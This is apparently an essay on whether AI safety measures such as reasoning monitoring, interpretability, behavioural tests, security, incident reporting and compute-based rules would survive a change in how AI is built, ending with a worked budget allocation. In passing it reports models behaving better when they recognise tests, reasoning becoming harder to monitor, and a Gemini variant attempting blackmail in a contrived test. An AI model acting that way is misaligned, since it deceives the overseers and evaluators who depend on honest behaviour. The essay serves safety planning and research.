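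2. Developers modify the recipe. They keep most of it but change a part that matters for safety, for example by letting the weights change during use or by having the model reason in vectors instead of words.
3. Another method replaces the recipe, such as a brain-like algorithm or reinforcement learning without human text.

| Measure | Feature it relies on | Recipe modified | Recipe replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
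| Reading written reasoning | Models do hard thinking in words | Lost if reasoning moves into vectors | Probably lost |
| Interpretability tools | Activations that researchers know how to read | Mostly adaptable | Uncertain |
| Alignment training | A start from human text, and weights that then stay fixed | Weaker if weights keep changing | Needs partial reinvention |
| Behavioural tests | The tested system is the one people use | Need constant repetition | Possible, with new tests |
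| Security | Valuable weights held in a few places | More versions to guard | The idea matters more than the weights |
| Incident reporting | Small failures come before large ones | Still works | Works only if progress is gradual |
| Rules triggered by training compute | Dangerous models need huge training runs | Mostly work | Fail if training is cheap |

### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, and a person or another AI system can check those steps for signs of trouble. This check works only as long as the model has to write down intermediate results to solve hard problems, and it reveals less as the model becomes able to do more of its reasoning internally.

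Some models' reasoning is already becoming harder to monitor under the present recipe. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Changes to the current recipe could make a model's reasoning even harder to read. If a network passed vectors from one step to the next, there would be few words to read. There would also be no reason to expect an agent that had never learned from human text to think in English.

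Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before using them in training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. The policy is voluntary and covers only Anthropic, so a competitor could still adopt a design that Anthropic had rejected.

### Interpretability beyond the transformer

Researchers use interpretability tools to examine a network's activations and find out what it is computing. Every neural network has activations, but a method developed on one kind of network may not work on another.

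Some of this research began with a different architecture. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a convolutional image-recognition network, which had no attention layers. They traced how it combined simple features, such as curves, into more complex ones, such as dogs' heads.

In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models. The first changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The second estimates, at each layer, which token the model will predict next. The third looks for correct answers inside models trained to give false ones. Most of the methods worked, and the researchers improved some by using the recurrent networks' compressed memory.

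This is encouraging for anyone who needs to inspect a hybrid model. But Mamba and RWKV, like transformers, learn by predicting the next token, so the experiment changed the architecture but not the training objective. It doesn't show whether the methods would work on LeCun's world models, which learn to predict representations.

Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, has newer evidence on both image and language models, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*, a post from October 2026. Researchers had long believed that networks pack several unrelated concepts into each neuron, which would make neurons very hard to interpret. Cammarata argues that they misread the early evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles", the directions in which a neuron can respond, had one main function.

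Some staff at OpenAI called this a historic advance, while several interpretability researchers were much less excited. Mowshowitz considers it solid work but warns that the 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent. If image and language networks are organised in similar ways despite different data and objectives, other deep networks may be too. That would help with a successor based on deep learning, but we could infer little from it about an algorithm that isn't.

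Other new tools are tied more closely to language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two networks together. One turns a vector of activations into a description in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards a closer match, so the description has to carry information about the vector. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped the company's auditors find cases where the model's activations indicated that it had recognised a test but its output did not mention this.

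Both networks start as copies of the model under study, so the method should suit a hybrid that writes text. But a world model for robots cannot write English, and neither could copies of it. Researchers could attach a separate language model, but would then have to check whether its descriptions were accurate.

Two of the leading teams have also moved towards work with nearer-term benefits. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the direct path to safe AGI. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both choices make sense if the current recipe becomes dangerous soon. But they leave fewer people studying the general principles most likely to apply to a new kind of network.

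### Alignment training and behavioural tests

Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This problem occurs within one family of models, made by one company with one training recipe.

Google DeepMind researchers have found a related problem, which is that removing bad examples from the training data often fails to remove unwanted traits from a model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini whose only post-training was on example answers. It tended to get dates wrong and, in a highly contrived test, to attempt blackmail. Engels and Nanda traced both traits largely to the "teacher" model that had written the example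 answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, whereas deleting the questions did not. The researchers still don't know what in the data carries the behaviour.

Even if a trained model generalises poorly to new situations, the training method may still work on a new architecture, because developers could run the same procedure again. Reinforcement learning from human judgements, for example, can in principle train any system that learns from rewards. The pre-trained model that this training starts from may be harder to replace. It has already learned a great deal about how people behave and what they approve of, and further training can build on that knowledge. An agent that has learned only from its own experience would have to acquire it some other way.

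Continual learning would cause problems after release. If the weights keep changing, later experience can weaken what alignment training achieved, and behavioural tests would go out of date. If 10,000 customers each have a copy that learns on the job, after a month there are 10,000 different systems, and the developer has tested only the one they all started from.

Even for frozen models, tests are an imperfect guide to behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observations of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although researchers worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. The models with better test scores still tended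 to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing them.

Behavioural tests can be run without knowing how a system works internally, so they are one of the easiest safety measures to keep if another method replaces the recipe. The tasks would have to change, since a test for a coding agent reveals little about a system that controls robots. Tests give a warning only if someone runs them before the system becomes dangerous.

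### Security and incident reports

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends treating an AI model like an employee who might be disloyal. The company would limit what the model can reach, log what it does and run it in an isolated environment. These measures don't depend on the transformer and would work for most systems that run on a company's own computers.

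Protecting weights from theft depends more on the present recipe, since the weights are worth guarding because they would be very expensive to train again. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also plans to move more research into such clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. If models built with a successor recipe were cheap to train, those secrets would be the main thing to protect, because anyone who learned the method could produce new weights. Methods are also harder to contain than files, because researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

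Incident reporting depends even less on architecture. A developer can report that an AI system attacked a computer network without knowing how it works inside. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

Incident reports help only if minor failures happen before disastrous ones and leave time to act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends deploying most technologies in stages and fixing problems as they appear, but rules this out as the main defence against harms that could seriously damage humanity. Byrnes expects that nobody will deploy the next kind of AI before it is able to take over, in which case there would be no minor incidents to report.

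### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Safety plans often take today's methods for granted without saying so. Google DeepMind's paper is unusually open about it. The first of its five core assumptions is that frontier systems will "continue to be developed within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future". The company wanted a plan it could carry out at any time, and it thought it couldn't plan without some basic model of how developers will build AI.

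The paper also gives six reasons to expect the current paradigm to continue until about 2030. Growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven past progress. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at historical rates, and that growth should keep making AI more capable. The current paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital. Its continued success reduces the incentive to invest in alternatives, and no mature alternative shows similar promise.

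OpenAI's perplexity curve and the mathematical results of 2026 support the first three reasons. The next two concern where the industry will invest, so they are good reasons to expect that no alternative will soon receive as much money as the current paradigm. They are much weaker evidence against a method that needs hardly any money.

The paper also uses "paradigm" very broadly, to cover scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding better algorithms for doing so. One of its two main examples is reinforcement learning combined with search, as in AlphaGo. By that definition, Silver's programme and probably LeCun's would belong to the current paradigm too. The assumption is therefore closer to saying that deep learning will continue than that the present recipe will. It could be true even if models stopped reasoning in words.

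If the assumption is wrong, the consequences depend on how it fails. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of the company's safety research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it was meant to address. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate", and the company would have to rethink its approach from the beginning.

The paper defers work on some risks until there is more evidence, and one of these now needs another look even though the paradigm has not changed. A model that learned enough while working on a problem might form new concepts and drift away from the goals its developers gave it. In 2025 the company did not address this risk directly because learning in context seemed far too weak. It cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and the limited ability of architectures at the time to reason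 through many steps in sequence. GPT-6 has since scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and some hybrid models can track a changing state in ways that ordinary transformers can't. These results weaken the company's reasons for waiting, though neither shows that models' goals drift.

It also deferred the risks of AI systems that edit their own weights, which it did not expect in the foreseeable future. Continual learning, the most widely proposed fix for the current approach, need not give a model direct control over its weights, but a system that chose its own training examples would come close. The fix therefore leads towards a risk that one of the most detailed safety plans leaves for later.

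### A successor too cheap to notice

Byrnes thinks the usual plans fail for a more basic reason, which is that a brain-like AI might need only a thousandth of the computation used to train PaLM, one of the largest language models published in 2022. That fraction is his guess. PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so if he is right, a brain-like AI would take 2.5 × 10²¹. A gaming graphics card that performed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could do that in about 290 days.

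In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could use it to train a superintelligence. He thinks it would help governments only marginally to know where every giant data centre is and what it is running, because the important work would be happening elsewhere, among researchers who test small models and publish the results. He considers government regulation of this research so unlikely that he sees no point in discussing it.

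Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help the people who want to replace them. A researcher working on an alternative can tell campaigners that they are on the same side. He says such researchers often describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness", and that they are sincere but mistaken.

One reply is that language models may become dangerous first. Someone who expects that to happen within two years has good reason to work on them now, even if a successor would be worse. Byrnes partly agrees. He says he doesn't want to discourage anyone from planning for the possibility that language models reach superintelligence, and he thinks different people should work on the two problems. But he complains that very few people are working on the risks from a successor. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance expect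 a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

It is also hard to prepare for an algorithm that nobody has found. A safety researcher in 2010 could not have designed a tool for reading a language model's reasoning. Some earlier work did carry over, though, such as the observation that a system trained on rewards may earn them in ways its designers did not intend.

Others doubt the estimate of computing power, which Byrnes doesn't defend in that essay. If weaker versions of the algorithm appear first, a large laboratory may well notice them, buy the start-up and scale up the method. Companies that governments already watch would then develop it. Data centres would matter even if Byrnes were right about training, because running millions of copies takes millions of chips. Overseeing data centres could make it harder for the first dangerous system to spread, though it would not prevent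 that system from being created.

### Rules triggered by training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because the scaling law links it to performance.

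The link between training computation and ability is loose even under the present recipe. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold, because the model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models unless lawmakers keep lowering it.

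A modified training recipe would make training computation harder to define. If a model keeps learning while in use, its training never ends, and someone has to decide whether to add up the computation of all its copies. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the developer's later fine-tuning.

The thresholds would be useless against a replacement that needed as little compute as the one Byrnes describes. His hypothetical superintelligence takes 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, one four-thousandth of the European limit. Even the human lifetime anchor in Cotra's report, 10²⁴ operations, is a tenth of the limit. Lowering the limit far enough to cover such systems would also cover a great deal of harmless research. The 7-billion-weight Olmo hybrid, for example, took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a hundred times as many as Byrnes's superintelligence.

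European law partly addresses this, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities or number of users, however much compute was used to train it. But someone has to notice the model first. The Commission's 2025 guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by whether they can generate language, or produce images or video from text, so a world model that only controls robots might not count as one.

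Some American proposals use other triggers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill that would base a developer's duties on its revenue and resources. The bill would cover OpenAI whatever architecture it used, but could miss a small group with a cheap method. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence", defined partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A rule based on ability applies in all three cases, but is the hardest kind to enforce in advance because nobody can measure the abilities of a system that doesn't exist yet.

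### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow AI progress so that safety work could keep up. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei's November essay rejected a complete pause and set out five principles for legislation.

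Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises proposed requirements for AI companies. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Outside experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

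Most of these principles assume that AI advances through large, separate training runs at a few known companies. The waiting period is the clearest example. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Anthropic's voluntary version, under which the company will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. If a model never stopped learning, the 14 days would never begin. A regulator could instead start the period whenever the model's abilities had risen by a set amount, but would then have to keep measuring them.

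Häggström objects that 14 days is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. This criticism applies even if the present recipe persists, and a longer wait would partly answer it.

Embedded evaluators depend less on the recipe. Someone with an employee's access could notice a laboratory testing a new learning algorithm long before it trained a large model. But an unpublished learning algorithm is what a company would most want to hide, and Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

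OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its pre-trained models as another way to track and pace progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. The measure works for transformers and hybrids, but a world model of LeCun's kind has no perplexity because it does not predict tokens. A company could therefore switch to a more capable method without any change in the measure regulators were watching.

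Slowing only the current approach might even hasten its replacement. Google DeepMind expects little investment in alternatives, partly because the current approach keeps producing progress. If the law slowed only that approach, investors would have more reason to fund others. Slowing automated AI research, as the employees' letter proposes, would have less of this effect if it covered the search for new methods as well as the improvement of old ones. The delay to a successor would depend on how much AI systems contribute to that search. Byrnes expects them to be helpful tools but thinks people will discover the successor.

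### The benefits and dangers of a shared design

A shared design makes oversight easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models, and other laboratories can use it because their models work in much the same way. Amodei's "race to the top" also depends on a shared design, since he expects competitors to adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. If five companies were building five unrelated kinds of AI, each would need its own tools, and regulators would need five kinds of expertise. Because training is expensive, governments also have fewer developers to watch.

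The drawback is that a flaw in the design affects everyone who uses it at once, as in a common-cause failure. Suppose five companies each use a monitoring system that misses a certain kind of misbehaviour 10 per cent of the time. All five systems would fail together once in 100,000 cases if their misses were independent, but once in ten if they all missed the same cases.

Engels and Nanda show one way that models come to share flaws. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, and unwanted traits can pass from teacher to student even when developers filter the answers. Good traits can pass on in the same way, and Engels and Nanda note that a desired behaviour is easier to give to later models once a teacher model has it. Google DeepMind's paper raises a similar concern that an AI system monitoring another may itself be misaligned and fail to report what it finds.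 A monitor built on a different model would be less likely to share the monitored system's fault.

For now, the benefits of a shared design probably outweigh the drawbacks. Safety researchers are few, and they have learned much more from studying one kind of model closely than they could have from studying five. The balance would change if tests kept missing the same problem at every company. A regulator can get some protection against this by requiring audits that use several unrelated methods, without asking anyone to build a different kind of AI.

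### Dividing a safety budget

Suppose a foundation has $20 million to spend on safety research and wants to divide it among the three cases. It needs to estimate the probability of each case, how much harm is at stake, how much of the work is worth starting now, and how much others already spend. A simple rule is

value of the next million = probability × stakes × share worth starting now / existing spending in millions

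Dividing by existing spending assumes that the best projects get money first, so each extra million achieves less. The share worth starting now is high if the work would take too long to leave until later, and low if today's work is unlikely to fit the eventual system. All the numbers below are invented, except the 60 per cent chance that the recipe suffices with at most modest changes. That figure comes from the earlier forecasting example and is split here between the first two cases.

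| | Recipe persists | Recipe modified | Recipe replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Stakes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share worth starting now | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Product of these three | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Existing spending | $80m | $15m | $5m |
| Value of the next million | 0.0035 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Share of the new $20m | $0 | $5m | $15m |

The stakes are twice as high in the third case because Byrnes expects a successor to be harder to align and to arrive with less warning. Only a quarter of the work is worth starting now, because nobody knows what the successor will look like.

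If nobody had spent anything yet, dividing $100 million among the three cases in proportion to the products would give about $41 million to the present recipe and $29 million to each of the other two. But others already spend $80 million on the present recipe, so the foundation's money does more good elsewhere. The foundation gives its first $10 million to the third case, which brings that case's total to $15 million, the same as the second's. It then splits the remaining $10 million equally between the second and third cases.

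The split is sensitive to the estimates for the third case:

| Change | Recipe modified | Recipe replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0m | $15.0m |
| Equal stakes in all three cases | $11.7m | $8.3m |
| Only 5% of work on a replacement is worth starting now | $18.3m | $1.7m |
| 90% chance that the recipe suffices | $19.3m | $0.7m |

In each version, the first case gets none of the new money but still receives two thirds of all spending, so the result doesn't mean it deserves less attention overall. A foundation that thinks much of the existing $80 million goes to ineffective projects should enter a lower figure, which would raise the value of adding to that spending.

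The foundation would also have to find projects worth funding. For the second case, it could pay for testing models that keep learning, or for interpretability tools for reasoning in vectors. For the third, Google DeepMind's paper mentions several long-term bets, including the science of deep learning, formal methods and "agent foundations" (the theory of how any goal-directed system behaves).

Some projects help in more than one case. Suppose security work is half as useful in each case as a project specialised for that case. At the start, $1 million spent on security is worth half the sum of the three values in the first table, or 0.028, which is less than the 0.040 from work on a replacement. Once the $20 million has raised spending on the second and third cases to $20 million each, another $1 million spent on either is worth 0.010, while $1 million spent on security is worth 0.012. The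 foundation should therefore fund specialised work on a replacement first and move some of the last few million to security.
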